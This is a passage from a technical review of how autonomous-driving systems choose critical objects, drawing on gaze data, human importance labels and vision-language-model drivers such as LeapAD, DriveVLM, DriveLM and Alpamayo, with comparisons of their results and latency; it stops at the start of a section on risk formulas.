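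The larger follow-up, *Mimicking human attention in driving scenarios for enhanced Visual Question Answering*, appeared in December 2025. The team recorded people's gaze and answers in a realistic driving scenario and used them to build a "Human Attention Filter", which keeps image features that matter to the task and suppresses distracting, irrelevant ones. The team evaluated three models, with detailed case studies of LXMERT and ViLBERT, which both process an image as a set of regions. Filtering improved the models' performance and brought their attention closer to the participants'.

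The study also examined failure cases to find the limits of filtering. A filter can suppress the object a question is about. If the participants rarely looked at a cyclist at the edge of the image, for example, the filter may weaken or remove the cyclist's features, and the model then has to answer a question about the cyclist from what remains. The result in a test is only a wrong answer, but a planner that used the same filter could fail to detect the cyclist at all. Better answers are also only indirect evidence about driving, because each question indicates what to look for, and a system driving on the road gets no such prompt.

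### Is gaze the same as attention?

The main objection to all these methods is that gaze is not the same as attention. Drivers monitor things peripherally and sometimes look without seeing, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude that gaze can't serve as a proxy for attention. This can affect object scores a lot. For example, the pedestrian in the street scene from section 1 is about 6 degrees to the side of the car ahead, so when a driver looks at the car, a map made with one-degree blobs gives the pedestrian a score of almost zero.

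According to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), expert drivers tend to use peripheral vision more and so need fewer eye movements. Gaze data may therefore miss more of what they notice than it does for less experienced drivers.

Drivers also look at things that don't matter. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that gaze data shows where drivers looked, not where they should have looked for safety, and may therefore be inadequate for training safety-critical models. In a test by Ke and colleagues, 20 people saw 60 recorded gaze maps and 60 generated by the DualGaze-VLM model, and judged whether each came from a human driver. They accepted 88% of the model's maps but only 56% of the real ones. The model may have learned an average pattern that looks sensible because it leaves out real drivers' stray glances. That would make its maps more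 convincing, but not necessarily better at finding hazards.

Where drivers look still reflects some of what they know. In BDD-A, the detector found 0.94 traffic lights per image, but viewers looked at only 0.18. Rong and colleagues explain that drivers mainly look at the lights for their own direction, a distinction a detector doesn't make. Combining many people's gaze also removes some individual distractions, so Zhuang and colleagues trained their system on the general pattern.

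Gaze data doesn't show why a viewer didn't look at an object. Viewers of BDD-A looked at fewer than a third of the people the detector found. Many of the others were probably irrelevant, but viewers may have missed some relevant people or monitored them with peripheral vision. A look is therefore reasonable evidence that an object matters, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

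### Does learning from gaze improve driving?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who tested their system in closed loop, meaning that it drove in a simulator that reacted to its actions. The system controlled the accelerator and brake and learned by trial and error. Its neural network used attention weights, which are numbers that set how much one element draws on another. For the first 500 steps of training, an extra penalty pushed these weights towards a predicted human gaze map. The penalty then stopped, and the system could adjust its focus freely.

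In a town it hadn't seen during training, the system followed another car without a collision in 62% of trials, compared with 18% for the same network without gaze. On left turns, it succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 33% without gaze. The results varied widely (±48 percentage points around the 62%).

The researchers also tested four scenarios with pedestrians or cars hidden behind other vehicles. They compared human gaze maps with random maps and with class activation maps, which show the image areas that most influenced a network's output. Average success across the four scenarios was 75% with human gaze, 72% with class activation maps, 56% with no guidance and 51% with random maps. Guiding attention towards sensible places clearly helped, but most of the benefit didn't require human gaze data. Class activation maps roughly doubled the training time, so a system may train faster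 with gaze maps once someone has recorded the gaze data.

Liu and colleagues also found a planning benefit, but they used human-labeled objects instead of gaze recordings. In 13% of the training scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans against recorded traffic, a person marked the position of the object that best explained the driving decision. The planner learned to name and locate such an object before writing its plan. It scored 91.1 out of 100, compared with 90.2 for a version that reasoned only in text. Choosing the object that mattered to the decision is closer to the purpose of object selection than recording where someone looked.

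If engineers do use drivers' gaze in training, giving it a small weight may work best. *GazeAct* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, found that recorded human gaze was a better training target than artificial gaze maps on every task. A very small weight on the gaze target gave the best results, while a weight 10,000 times larger made the robots perform worse than with no gaze training.

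## Can a system learn importance from human labels?

Researchers can ask annotators to mark the important objects in driving videos, instead of recording where people look. A network trained on these labels learns to give similar objects high importance scores. Unlike a gaze recording, labels can cover several objects at the same moment. *Interaction Graphs for Object Importance Estimation* (2020) gives the example of everyone in a group crossing the road.

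### Early models

In *Are All Objects Equal?*, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2017) showed 18 people videos from the KITTI dataset in a driving simulator. The participants watched each video twice, imagining they were driving, and rated the objects in every tenth frame from 1 (high importance) to 3 (low). By the median rating, only about 4% of the objects were highly important, including nearly half of the cyclists but only 2% of the vehicles. Objects close to the car received every level of importance, so distance alone could not predict the ratings. Object detectors trained with the ratings made fewer errors on important objects.

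In *Goal-oriented Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, Gao, Tawari and Martin (2019) added the car's route. They filmed 743 passes through junctions in California and told the annotators which way the car was going. For each tracked object, their network combined one second of appearance, motion and position with the curvature of roughly the next 10 metres of the car's path. Including the path raised average precision (AP) from 42.7% to 51.7% on left turns and from 48.8% to 58.3% on right turns. Over all frames it added less than two points, because most frames showed the car going straight. Even perfect importance scores would have given an AP of only 87.3%, because the detector and tracker made errors.

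Objects also affect one another's importance. If a pedestrian starts to cross between the ego vehicle and the car in front, the car in front matters less. *Interaction Graphs for Object Importance Estimation* therefore uses a network that passes information between objects before scoring each one. In 2022, *Important Object Identification with Semi-Supervised Learning for Autonomous Driving* treated importance as a yes-or-no question and trained a network partly on unlabelled video.

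### The Traffic Object Importance dataset

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On-Road Object Importance Estimation*, relabelled KITTI with more checking and called the result Traffic Object Importance (TOI). An experienced driver watched ten frames, marked one important object, then watched the same frames again to find the next, until none remained. A second experienced driver checked the labels. The two discussed any disagreements, and a third annotator joined if they couldn't resolve one. These checks can catch slips, but the second driver sees the first driver's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who label separately.

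TOI has 9,858 frames from 28 scenes, which is only about 16 minutes of driving at ten frames a second. The frames contain 44,120 labelled objects, of which 5,052 are important.

### How the TOI model scores an object

The model from Nan and colleagues takes a clip of 16 frames and the car's turning rate at the start of the clip. Its first module describes each object:

S = SelfAttention(mean V, mean M)

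T = Linear(SelfAttention(LSTM(V), LSTM(M)))

V holds the object's appearance in each frame, and M holds its optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames. S averages both over the clip and keeps spatial information such as size and position. T comes from an LSTM, a network that processes frames in order, so it captures how the object changes over time. Self-attention lets each part of a description draw on the other parts, and Linear adjusts the length of the result.

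A second module adds the scene and the driver's intention:

C = G × w

S′ = CrossAttention(S, C) + S

G comes from a map that labels every pixel by category, such as road. From this the model can learn, for instance, that a cyclist outside the drivable area usually matters less. The grid w represents the intention by giving one part of the image a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 1. The higher weight goes to the centre when the car goes straight, the right side in a left turn, and the left side in a right turn. The right side is chosen for left turns because earlier research found that drivers turning left pay more attention to the right. Cross-attention then adds information from the weighted scene to the object's description. The model infers the intention from how fast the car is already turning, so a car waiting to turn left would get the weights for going straight.

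The third module uses lane markings to represent traffic rules:

R = CrossAttention(L, T) + T

R′ = c × R, where c is 1 or 0.001

L holds the positions of the lane markings, which a separate detector finds. In the street scene from section 1, a marking between the ego vehicle and the oncoming car would be a reason to give that car a low score. A small network determines whether lanes matter for each object. If they don't, as with a car parked at the roadside, c reduces R almost to zero. Because R includes T, this also removes much of the information about the object's motion, which could be a problem if the parked car starts to pull out.

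The last step adds the two descriptions, and a small network (an MLP) turns the sum into the probability that the object is important:

importance = Softmax(MLP(Linear(S′) + R′))

### Results on TOI, and why accuracy misleads

The model reached an AP of 60% on TOI, compared with 50% for the next best method, the route-based network from Gao and colleagues. To see where the improvement came from, Nan and colleagues trained versions with some modules missing.

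| Information used | AP | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object features only | 20% | 25% |
| Object features and lane markings | 31% | 35% |
| Object features, scene and intention | 52% | 39% |
| Everything | 60% | 54% |

The scene map contributed most. Removing it lowered the full model's AP to 35%, while removing the intention weights lowered it to 49%. Lane markings helped only when the model could ignore them. When it had to use them for every object, AP was 46%, lower than with no lane markings.

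Most of these differences don't show up in accuracy, the share of all objects that a model classifies correctly. Only 11.5% of the objects in TOI are important, so a model that selects nothing classifies 88.5% of them correctly. Two of the methods that Nan and colleagues tested, the interaction-graph network and the semi-supervised one, selected nothing on the test frames. Their recall was zero, but their accuracy was 91%, compared with 92% for the best model. Their APs, which don't depend on a cutoff, were 16% and 23%. A random ranking would score roughly 10%, so the two networks had learned a little about importance.

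The model would probably score below its AP of 60% on new streets. Nan and colleagues split the frames at random, so a test frame may come a tenth of a second after a training frame. They also gave the model the true box around every object, which removes detection errors, and they reported no error bars.

In one of the model's failures, the self-driving car was moving slowly and the lane detector found no markings. The model treated the car directly ahead as an unimportant parked car. A planner that used these scores as a hard filter would have discarded the vehicle it was most likely to hit.

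### What DRAMA and Rank2Tell ask annotators to record

In other datasets, annotators give reasons as well as labels. Malla, Choi and colleagues (2023) built *DRAMA* from 91 hours of driving in Tokyo, keeping 17,785 two-second clips in which the driver braked in response to something. Annotators first recorded whether there was a risk, what the driver intended and what the driver should do. If there was a risk, they drew a box around one important object, recorded its type, appearance, location and motion, and explained the risk in a sentence.

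Vehicles make up 72% of the important objects in DRAMA, and pedestrians and cyclists 20%. Malla and colleagues trained a network to draw the box and write the explanation. They measured the overlap between its box and the annotator's (the shared area divided by the combined area). The average was 74% for vehicles but only 29% for pedestrians and 27% for cyclists. A small misplacement reduces the overlap more when the box is small, but averages this low suggest that the network often chose the wrong object. In one failure, it chose the object closest to the car, while the annotator had marked another that was heading towards the car.

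*UniDrive* (2026) adds the ego vehicle's intention and a suggested safe action to DRAMA's annotations. *DriveSafe* (2026) produces a similar set of answers for each video, including a yes-or-no judgement of risk and a box around the risky object.

In *Rank2Tell*, Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used far fewer clips but let annotators mark any number of objects as important. The 116 clips last about 20 seconds each and show a car passing through a junction. Five annotators labelled every clip and rated each important object high, medium or low. They also recorded details such as whether a pedestrian was looking at the car, how the car responded, and why the object mattered. Sachdeva and colleagues chose three levels because a yes-or-no choice leaves no room for ambiguous cases, while a continuous scale encourages guessing.

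An object can be important in this sense without being dangerous. In one scene, all five annotators marked a green light as important because it allowed the car to turn right. Section 6 discusses labels for how threatening an object is.

The network that Sachdeva and colleagues trained did worst on the levels that people found hardest to agree on:

| Level | At least three of five annotators agreed | All five agreed | Network's F1 |
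|---|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 28% | 59% |
| Medium | 66% | 6% | 29% |
| Low | 62% | 1% | 20% |
| Not important | 99% | 86% | 93% |

With the three levels merged into one "important" class, the network's F1 rose to 78%. The two older methods that selected nothing on TOI scored 56% and 64% on the same test, so their failure on TOI may have been due as much to training or the choice of cutoff as to their design.

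Sachdeva and colleagues also added a penalty for underestimating importance to the training formula. If the true level is k steps above the predicted one, the formula multiplies the error by a factor λk. But they set every factor to 1 in their own model, so the penalty had no effect on these results.

### Predicting what each object is doing first

Ling, Wan and colleagues (2026) split the task into two stages in *A Two-Stage Framework for Ego-Centric Key Object Identification via Object State Prediction*. They collected 1,500 videos in which people had marked one key object in each two-second segment, the object that best explained the car's immediate response.

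The first stage classifies what each object is doing in relation to the ego vehicle. A pedestrian or vehicle may be cutting in, blocking the way or having no impact, and a traffic light may be red, turning red or having no impact. The network works from five samples half a second apart, using the object's appearance, its size in the image and its position relative to the bottom centre of the frame, which stands in for the ego vehicle. The second stage combines five facts about each object:

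F = [state, type, Δx, Δy, Δd]

The last three are the changes in horizontal position, vertical position and estimated distance over the two seconds. A transformer, a network built on attention weights, compares the objects and selects the highest-scoring one. Ling and colleagues retrained two earlier methods on the same videos for comparison. The numbers measure how often each method picked the right key object.

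| Type of key object | Two-stage method | DRUformer | Object-induced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 78% | 69% | 62% |
| Person | 76% | 71% | 65% |
| Traffic light | 71% | 63% | 59% |
| Stop sign | 94% | 82% | 71% |

Accuracy is more meaningful here than on TOI, because the method must always choose one object and can't score well by choosing none. The method still missed the key object in about a quarter of the cases where that object was a person. The first stage, which used a separate network for each type of object, classified states correctly for 83% of pedestrians and 77% of cars, compared with 71% and 64% for one shared network.

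In congestion, the method sometimes picked a nearby object that had no influence on the car. It also confused signals for different lanes when the camera position varied between datasets. In another case, the car ahead had stopped well short of the line at a red light. The method chose the light, but the annotators had chosen the car ahead because stopping early suggested a hidden hazard.

Allowing only one key object can also put wrong labels in the training data. Ling and colleagues took other objects from the same videos as negative examples and labelled them as having no impact. In the street scene, an annotator would have to choose between the car ahead and the pedestrian. If the annotator chose the car, the pedestrian could be labelled as having no impact, despite being on a collision course.

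### Disagreement, hindsight and rare hazards

People disagree about pedestrians as well as marginal objects. In one right turn in Rank2Tell, four of the five annotators marked one pedestrian on the crossing as important, but only one annotator marked a second pedestrian there. In another scene, two annotators did not mark a crossing pedestrian at all. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may reserve high importance for the closest object, which was a truck in that scene. They found, as did Ohn-Bar and Trivedi, that ratings varied with the annotator's age and driving experience, so the choice of annotators affects what a network learns.

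The labels also depend on the rule for combining annotators' votes. Sachdeva and colleagues ignore the annotators who left an object unmarked and take the most common importance level among the rest, choosing the higher level in a tie. A pedestrian marked by only two of five people therefore still counts as important, whereas a simple majority vote would discard that pedestrian. This cautious rule produces more false alarms, but for a system that might drop unselected objects, a false alarm is usually less harmful than missing an important object.

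Hindsight can also distort the labels. An annotator who has seen a pedestrian stop at the kerb may call that pedestrian unimportant, although a driver could not have known the pedestrian would stop. Sachdeva and colleagues limited this by showing annotators only the previous four seconds, along with the car's speed and intended direction, whereas DRAMA's annotators saw the whole clip before labelling it. The choice of clips adds a related bias. If the driver overlooked a hazard and never braked, the clip didn't enter DRAMA, so a network trained on it has little chance to learn about hazards that drivers miss.

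All these datasets contain few examples of rare hazards. The 5,052 important labels in TOI come from only 28 scenes, and many are for the same object in successive frames. Ling and colleagues had 1,565 pedestrian examples, a third of them labelled as having no impact, and have yet to add cyclists, roadworks signs and emergency vehicles. More labelling is expensive because careful annotators watch the same second of video several times. *CoRE* (2026) reduces the cost by training a model to locate the risky object from labels for whole videos. Cheaper labels don't help if nobody has filmed the hazard, but simulated datasets such as HOIST (section 7) can include events that are rare on real roads.

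## How do language-model drivers choose and describe critical objects?

The networks in section 4 score boxes that a detector has already drawn. A vision-language model (VLM) can select objects more directly, by writing a list of them. An image encoder first turns each camera picture into image tokens, each a set of numbers representing part of the picture. A language model takes these tokens and a written instruction and produces text one token at a time, where a text token is a word or part of a word. The critical objects are the ones listed in this text, which might, for example, mention a cyclist and give the corners of a box around them.

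A language-model driver's list of critical objects usually has no importance scores, so an engineer who wants higher recall has to change the instruction or the training examples rather than lower a cutoff.

### From images to a decision in LeapAD

*Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes LeapAD, a system modeled on human attention that drives in the CARLA simulator. Its vision-language model, Qwen-VL-7B, receives camera images and an instruction to describe the key objects that may affect driving.

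In principle, each object has four attributes: its category, such as cyclist or stop sign; its position, given as a box in the image, a lane and a distance; its direction of motion; and the reason it matters. For example, a stop sign on the right matters to a car going straight because the car has to stop at the junction.

While driving, LeapAD prompts a vision-language model (VLM) to describe the critical objects but not to explain why they are critical. In one example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 6.7 m/s, and the VLM lists a red light 21 m ahead and three vehicles between 32 and 48 m away, with a bounding box and a direction for each vehicle. A separate language model then works out what matters. It outputs that the car must obey the red light and chooses to stop.

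LeapAD has two decision models, based on the psychological theory that people think both quickly by habit and slowly by reasoning. The slow model is GPT-4, which receives the object list, the car's speed and steering, and traffic rules. The fast model is Qwen1.5-1.8B, a much smaller model that Ma and colleagues trained on GPT-4's decisions. It runs about five times faster. Twice a second, the decision model chooses to accelerate, slow down, carry on or stop, and a simple controller turns the choice into throttle, brake and steering. Each command to slow down lowers the target speed by 1 m/s.

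The fast model also gets help from a memory of past cases. Each case holds a scene description, GPT-4's reasoning and its decision. To find cases that resemble the present scene, LeapAD shortens the description to categories, lanes and distances and converts it into a list of numbers, e. It then compares this list with the one for each stored case:

similarity = (e_now · e_past) / (‖e_now‖ × ‖e_past‖)

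The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. LeapAD puts the most similar cases, usually three, into the fast model's prompt.

This design makes an omission worse. If the VLM leaves the pedestrian out of its description of the street scene from section 1, the fast model has no information about the pedestrian, and the memory search is likely to return ordinary cases of following a car under a green light, where continuing was correct.

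LeapAD also learns from its accidents. It keeps the last ten descriptions and decisions, one per second, and after a collision GPT-4 looks for the mistake and writes a corrected case for the memory. In one example, the fast model had chosen to keep going when a vehicle was 7 m ahead, and GPT-4 concluded that the car should have stopped. But GPT-4 works only from the text, and the correction changes only the decision model's memory, which Ma and colleagues name as a limitation. If the VLM didn't list the object that the car hit, the correction won't train it to do so next time.

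### What LeapVAD changed

LeapAD's VLM used images from a single moment. Its successor, *LeapVAD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025), uses five frames, taken half a second apart in the simulator, so its VLM can estimate how fast an object is moving and whether it is getting closer. For the pedestrian in the street scene, the description could include a walking speed of 1.4 m/s.

The article's abstract mentions descriptions of appearance, motion and risk, but the description that LeapVAD uses while driving covers only what the object is, where it is and how it is moving. The decision model has to infer the danger from those facts. The training data does include questions about how important each object is and why, so LeapVAD's risk attribute is mainly a training aid, not a number of the kind explained in section 6.

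Vision-language models (VLMs) can describe objects incorrectly. On 5,000 simulated frames, the two VLMs that Ma and colleagues tested estimated distance and speed less accurately than a system built on a dedicated depth model. At night, a VLM sometimes described lights as vehicles.

LeapVAD also searches its memory differently, using a small network that converts the front camera image and the car's own state into 256 numbers. In training, the network learns to give two scenes similar numbers if they call for nearly the same steering or the same choice about braking. The search is probably less vulnerable to the VLM's omissions, because a pedestrian whom the VLM left out is still in the image. The fast model would still lack a description of the pedestrian, but the cases retrieved for its prompt might be ones in which the car braked.

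Finally, LeapVAD can change lanes, and it has a new planner that compares possible trajectories for the next five seconds. One of the planner's criteria is avoiding obstacles, so it may prevent some collisions whatever the language model decides.

### Results in the simulator

Both systems drove in closed loop on routes in Town05, one of CARLA's simulated towns. The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or other infraction. The table compares the two systems with three conventional neural networks that use only cameras (VAD, TCP and Roach) and one that also uses lidar (InterFuser). The LeapVAD scores were calculated from its reported gains over LeapAD, 5.3% on the short routes and 42.6% on the long ones.

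| System | Short routes | Long routes |
|---|---|---|
| LeapAD | 83.1 | 51.7 |
| LeapAD with no memories from Town05 | 75.7 | not reported |
| LeapAD's VLM with GPT-4 making every decision | 81.3 | not reported |
| LeapVAD | about 87.5 | about 73.7 |
| VAD | 64.3 | 30.3 |
| Roach | 65.3 | 43.6 |
| TCP | not reported | 57.2 |
| InterFuser (with lidar) | 95.0 | 68.3 |

LeapAD did well given that its VLM learned from only 11,000 labelled examples, compared with InterFuser's 3 million. But its best score came with a memory that included drives in the test town and corrections for accidents there. The score of 75.7 is a better guide to how it would do in a new place. The short routes also average only 70 m, about five seconds of driving at 14 m/s. LeapAD completed all the long routes, but infractions cut its score there by almost half. Ma and colleagues' claim that LeapAD is better than every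 camera-only method holds for the short routes in their comparison but not for the long ones, where TCP scored higher.

LeapVAD improved substantially on the long routes. It drove more cautiously than LeapAD and sometimes ran out of time. Most of its memory came from other towns, which makes the test fairer, but about 100 corrections came from Town05. Reflecting on accidents added 4.4 points to its score on the short routes.

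These results don't show whether selecting critical objects helped. Ma and colleagues varied the VLM, the number of past cases in the prompt, the size of the memory, the search method and the use of reflection. Neither article compares these results with those of the same decision model given a description of every detected object, which would isolate the effect of object selection. The number of past cases did matter. In a LeapAD test with a smaller memory, the score rose from 51.8 with no past cases to 72.3 with three, while the object descriptions stayed the same.

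### The attributes in DriveVLM and DriveLM

*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, presents a more detailed scheme. Its VLM takes current images and images from one, two and three seconds earlier. It first describes the weather, time of day, road and lane, then lists the critical objects with a category and a box for each. These can include objects that an ordinary detector has no category for, such as debris or an unusual animal.

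The model then analyses each object's static attributes, motion states and particular behaviours, though usually only one or two of these apply. Static attributes are lasting properties, such as a lorry's oversized cargo. Motion states cover position, direction and current action. Particular behaviours are gestures or special actions, such as a police officer waving the car on. The model uses this analysis to predict how each object will affect the ego vehicle, summarise the scene and choose a sequence of manoeuvres from 17 types. It expands the sequence into a decision with an action, a subject and a duration, and finally writes the trajectory as a series of coordinates.

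In this scheme, the pedestrian from the street scene might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category and box | Pedestrian, with the corners of a box in the image |
| Static attributes | None that affect the decision |
| Motion state | 28 m ahead and 2 m from the ego vehicle's path, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s |
| Particular behavior | None |
| Influence on the ego vehicle | Will step into its path in about 1.4 s, when the vehicle is 8 m away |
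| Decision | Slow down (action) for the pedestrian (subject) until the path is clear (duration) |

The influence entry is the most useful to a planner and the hardest to get right. If a VLM estimated that the pedestrian was 4 m from the path when the true distance was 2 m, it would predict that the ego vehicle passes first and might recommend continuing.

*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed form with linked questions. The first questions cover which objects are important, what each looks like and how it is moving. Later ones cover what each object will do next, whether it will be in the ego vehicle's way, and which actions would lead to a collision with it. The last ones cover the ego vehicle's behavior, given as one of five speed levels and one of five steering levels, and then its trajectory. The model receives the answers to earlier questions as context for later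 ones. Links can also run between objects, so the model can use an answer about a pedestrian to answer a question about the car that has to wait for that pedestrian.

| | LeapAD and LeapVAD | DriveVLM | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Category, and a traffic light's colour | Category and static attributes | Visual description |
| Position | Box, lane and distance | Box and position | Location in the image |
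| Motion | Direction; LeapVAD adds speed and trend | Direction and current action | Present movement and future state |
| Gestures | No separate field | Particular behaviors | No separate field |
| Why the object matters | A reason, mostly in training data | Influence on the ego vehicle | Whether it will be in the way, and which actions would hit it |

DriveLM's question about collisions comes closest to a risk attribute because it links the danger to the ego vehicle's possible actions. For the pedestrian, the answer would be "keeping the same speed". LeapAD's description contains the facts needed for that answer, but the decision model has to infer it.

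### Does describing the objects improve the plan?

The most direct evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who tested DriveVLM on nuScenes with and without its analysis of critical objects. The test was open-loop, meaning it compared the planned trajectory with the one the human driver took.

| Version of DriveVLM | Error after 1 s | Error after 3 s | Average error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
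| Plan only | 0.19 m | 0.89 m | 0.49 m | 0.36% |
| With critical objects | 0.20 m | 0.75 m | 0.44 m | 0.35% |
| With critical objects and 3D detections | 0.18 m | 0.68 m | 0.40 m | 0.27% |

The critical-object analysis made the plan more like the human driver's, mainly three seconds ahead, but hardly changed how often the plan led to a collision. Precise positions from an ordinary 3D detector reduced collisions much more. The version with critical objects also writes more text before it plans, so some of its gain may come from the extra steps rather than from which objects it mentions. FocusDrive, which names one object before planning, had a similarly small gain (Section 3).

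Sima and colleagues tested which facts about an object are useful. They trained their model with more and more of the questions and measured how often it predicted the right combination of speed and steering on nuScenes.

| Answers the model had as context | Correct behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| Which objects are important | 54.7% |
| The above, plus how they are moving | 55.3% |
| The above, plus what they look like | 53.9% |
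| The above, plus what they will do next | 58.8% |
| All nine kinds of question | 57.5% |

When the model used questions, predicting what each object would do next helped most, while describing its appearance made the result slightly worse. This makes sense because whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road matters more for planning than the colour of their jacket. The differences of one or two points could be noise.

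The model did best with no questions. Mistakes in early answers could be one cause, since they become context for later ones. But when Sima and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with correct ones, the quality of the model's answers about perception, prediction and planning barely rose, from 72.5 to 72.9 out of 100. Those answers don't include the final choice of behavior, which early mistakes could still affect.

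The questions did help on unfamiliar data. On 1,000 images from Waymo's dataset, which uses different cameras, the full set of questions raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.7% for behavior and from 43.9% to 54.3% for speed. Written steps may be more useful when a model can't rely on patterns from its training data. This test was also open-loop, so it didn't measure how the car would cope with the results of its own mistakes.

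### Where the labels come from, and how hindsight gets in

A VLM learns what to list from examples, so its idea of a critical object depends on whoever, or whatever, labelled them. LeapAD's examples come from three sources. About 6,000 frames come from Rank2Tell, where five people judged importance, and from DriveLM's human-labelled data. The other 5,000 come from CARLA, and Ma and colleagues labelled those with a rule. An object in front or to either side is critical if it is

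- a vehicle or cyclist within 20 m, or within 60 m in the ego vehicle's lane
- a pedestrian within 40 m
- a stop sign, or a traffic light that controls the ego vehicle's direction.

Ma and colleagues collected the CARLA examples for the closed-loop tests, so LeapAD's selection in those tests depends at least as much on a distance rule as on human attention. The rule works for the street scene, where it picks out the car ahead, the pedestrian and the green light, but it does less well elsewhere. It would leave a car approaching a junction from the side at 14 m/s unlabelled at 25 m, although the car is less than two seconds away. The 40 m limit for pedestrians also ignores the ego vehicle's speed. At 14 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 s stops in 35 m, so 40 m is enough, but at 20 m/s it needs 59 m. The trained VLM doesn't follow the rule strictly. In the red-light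 example, it listed vehicles beyond 30 m that seem to be in other lanes.

DriveLM also has both human-made and software-generated labels. For its nuScenes part, people chose the moments, picked the key objects and answered most of the questions, and checkers sent a whole batch back if a 10% sample contained too many errors. For its CARLA part, a rule-based program drove the car, and software wrote the questions and answers from the simulator's data and the rules that the program had triggered. These labels are consistent, but they depend on the program's driving rules, which set its speed according to the vehicle ahead, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. The program may therefore not slow down for a van that could be hiding a child, and the labels would not include a reason to slow down either.

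DriveVLM's labels are vulnerable to the hindsight problem from section 4. Tian and colleagues gave annotators a tool that let them replay any part of a video, including what happened after the moment being labelled. Three people checked each label, but they may also have seen the later footage. A model trained on such labels can learn to describe road users' intentions without evidence, such as a cyclist's intention to swerve.

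The choice of which moment to label has a similar effect. Tian and colleagues usually labelled a frame 0.5 to 1 second before the driver changed speed or direction, to allow time to react. The model therefore gets many examples in which something is about to require action, but fewer from the earlier period, when a careful driver would already be watching a pedestrian. Automatic labelling doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because engineers sometimes give the labelling model the path the car later took.

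LeapVAD is designed to use hindsight when correcting decisions after accidents. In one case, the car hit a cyclist, and GPT-4o's correction was to slow down seven seconds earlier. This correction is useful if the description from that moment gave a reason to slow down. Otherwise, the memory now contains an example of braking for no visible reason, and enough such examples could make the car needlessly cautious.

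### The Chain of Causation in Alpamayo

More recent systems write less and connect the text to the trajectory differently. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a VLA that writes a Chain of Causation, a short explanation linking a driving decision to what caused it. For the street scene, it might write "Slow down because a pedestrian is about to enter the lane from the right." The model mentions only objects that help explain the decision, rather than filling in a form for every object. This is close to the "active" class in section 2. It would normally leave out the parked van and the oncoming car, and it might also leave out a pedestrian who isn't yet affecting the plan.

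Nvidia built the training data with large-scale automatic labelling and some human involvement. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make the model's explanations match its driving.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the model gets from images to a trajectory. The VLM processes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction, then writes the explanation. A second network, called the action expert, produces the trajectory. Its training mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε:

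z = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

target = a − ε

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1, and the action expert learns to predict the target, which is the recorded action minus the noise. If the recorded action were a single number, −2, and the noise were 1, the mixture at t = 0.5 would be −0.5 and the target would be −3. When the car drives, the action expert starts from pure noise and follows its predictions until it reaches a trajectory.

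In LeapAD, the decision model receives the list of objects but no images, so an object missing from the list can't affect its decision. Alpamayo's action expert has access to the VLM's internal data for the whole input, including the images, as well as for the explanation. An object that the explanation leaves out can therefore still change the trajectory. This protects against some omissions, but it also means that a person can't tell from the explanation alone which objects the car responded to. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench* that the text strongly influences the trajectory in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in Orion (see section 8).

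DriveVLM-Dual, a version of DriveVLM with a different safeguard, compares the VLM's critical objects with those from an ordinary 3D detector. If an object's box and category match a detection, the VLM receives its measured position, orientation and past path. If nothing matches, as may happen with debris, the VLM keeps the object and relies on the image. A conventional driving system with its own perception runs alongside the VLM and can use the VLM's trajectory as a starting point for its own. An object that the VLM leaves out can still affect the final plan through this second system, so the VLM's list prioritizes some objects without excluding the others from planning.

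### The time it takes to write

The table shows how far a car travels while each system produces one output. The systems ran on different hardware and wrote different amounts of text, so the distances indicate the scale of the problem but don't rank the systems.

| System | Time per output | Distance covered at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM's model | about 6.3 s | 88 m |
| DriveVLM on a vehicle's chip | 0.41 s | 5.7 m |
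| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.72 s | 10 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 0.15 s | 2.1 m |

Tian and colleagues reached 0.41 s on a production vehicle. They used a language model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, compressed the image tokens and predicted several words ahead. In their tests of that last technique, the outputs were only about 40 tokens long, or roughly one or two sentences. Fully describing five objects would take longer, so the time limit also restricts how many objects a system can describe. Ma and colleagues think LeapVAD needs too much computation to use directly on real vehicles, and suggest using it for slower decisions alongside a faster controller.

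The last row comes from *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which sped up Alpamayo 1.5 nearly fivefold on a single graphics processor, partly by storing the network's numbers less precisely. The faster version's trajectory error was within a tenth of a metre of the original's, and it had fewer collisions in simulation. At about 6.6 outputs per second, writing an explanation is no longer obviously too slow for city driving, though a car's processor may be less powerful than the one tested.

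Other researchers are trying to avoid written reasoning. *RT-VLA* (2026) trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, because large models and word-by-word reasoning both add delay. *LaST-VLA* (2026) replaces the written steps with internal numerical ones, on the grounds that text is slow and can describe things that aren't there. It reports better driving on several benchmarks. But a system that reasons in numbers leaves no list of critical objects to check, so an engineer has to run experiments to find out whether it considered a particular pedestrian.

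## How is an object's risk calculated?

A risk attribute describes how dangerous an object is to the ego vehicle. A language-model driver may express it in a sentence (section 5), but most planners need a number or a level. Engineers can calculate risk from how the object and the ego vehicle are moving, or multiply the probability of a collision by its severity. They can also model a field of risk around each object, or train a network to produce a score. These four approaches can rank the same objects differently, and a high score doesn't mean the same thing in each.

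### Formulas based on motion

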